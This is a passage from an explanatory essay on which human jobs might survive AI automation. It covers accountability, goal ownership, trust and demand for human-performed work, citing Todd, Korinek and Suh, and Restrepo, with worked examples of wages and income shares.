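Goedecke looks instead for tasks at which models haven't improved. Besides familiarity with a codebase, he picks technical communication, because he thinks newer models explain themselves worse than some older ones. Nobody can grade good writing automatically, and AI developers have cared more about solving hard problems. But he thinks people with good taste could in principle grade models' writing for training, despite some practical obstacles. This advantage may therefore last only until a developer decides to train models that way.

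### Work that does not depend on being better

People could keep some work even if AI did it better. The law may require a person to be accountable, somebody has to be responsible for the goals, customers may not trust AI, and some simply want a human. Todd thinks these factors could outlast AI's technical weaknesses, but doubts whether there would be enough of these jobs to keep wages high.

Legal responsibility can be important without employing many people. Suppose a structural engineer spends 100 hours on a design, 2 of them on the final check and signature. If agents do the other 98 hours, one engineer can sign 50 designs in the time one used to take. Unless people build 50 times as much, most engineers lose this work. A legislature could protect more jobs by setting a minimum time for each check, and Todd expects professional groups to lobby for rules of this kind. But such limits reduce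 output. In Korinek and Suh's model, when a government slows automation to keep wages growing, the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had.

Ownership of goals supports even fewer paid jobs. An agent that plans better than a firm's owner still has to learn what she wants. But if agents can learn this by questioning her and then do the work of her 50 employees, she is the only person the firm needs. She then earns profits because she owns the firm, not because she is good at describing what she wants. Todd suggests that governments might pay people to state their preferences, but almost anyone could do that, so it probably wouldn't pay much.

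Trust could support many more jobs for a while, because much of what doctors, lawyers and auditors do today depends on it. But whether people keep trusting humans over AI depends on AI's record. Korinek and Suh note that if AI judges proved fairer and more consistent than human ones, it might become hard to justify leaving cases to people. Slow organisational change may also keep people in their jobs, though an AI agent that could join a team as a remote employee does would spread faster than earlier technology.

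Demand for work done by people could support the most jobs, because an hour with a human nurse or teacher takes an hour of somebody's time. Restrepo doubts that people will hold to this preference at any price. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from far better AI care because it lacked a human touch. In his model, enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, so the wage ceiling applies here too. Korinek and Suh allow for jobs that society never hands over to AI, such as those of priests and judges, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when AI could do everything.

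How much people would spend on such work matters more than how many jobs it includes. Suppose workers now receive 60% of a country's income. AI then triples the country's income and does all the work except what customers insist a person do. If people spend 20% of the new income on this work, and all of it goes to wages, total pay is the same as before. If they spend 5%, total pay falls to a quarter of what it was. Most of the money would go to people such as carers, teachers and musicians. An engineer who reviews agents' code would have to retrain to earn any of it, since few customers care whether a person checked the code.
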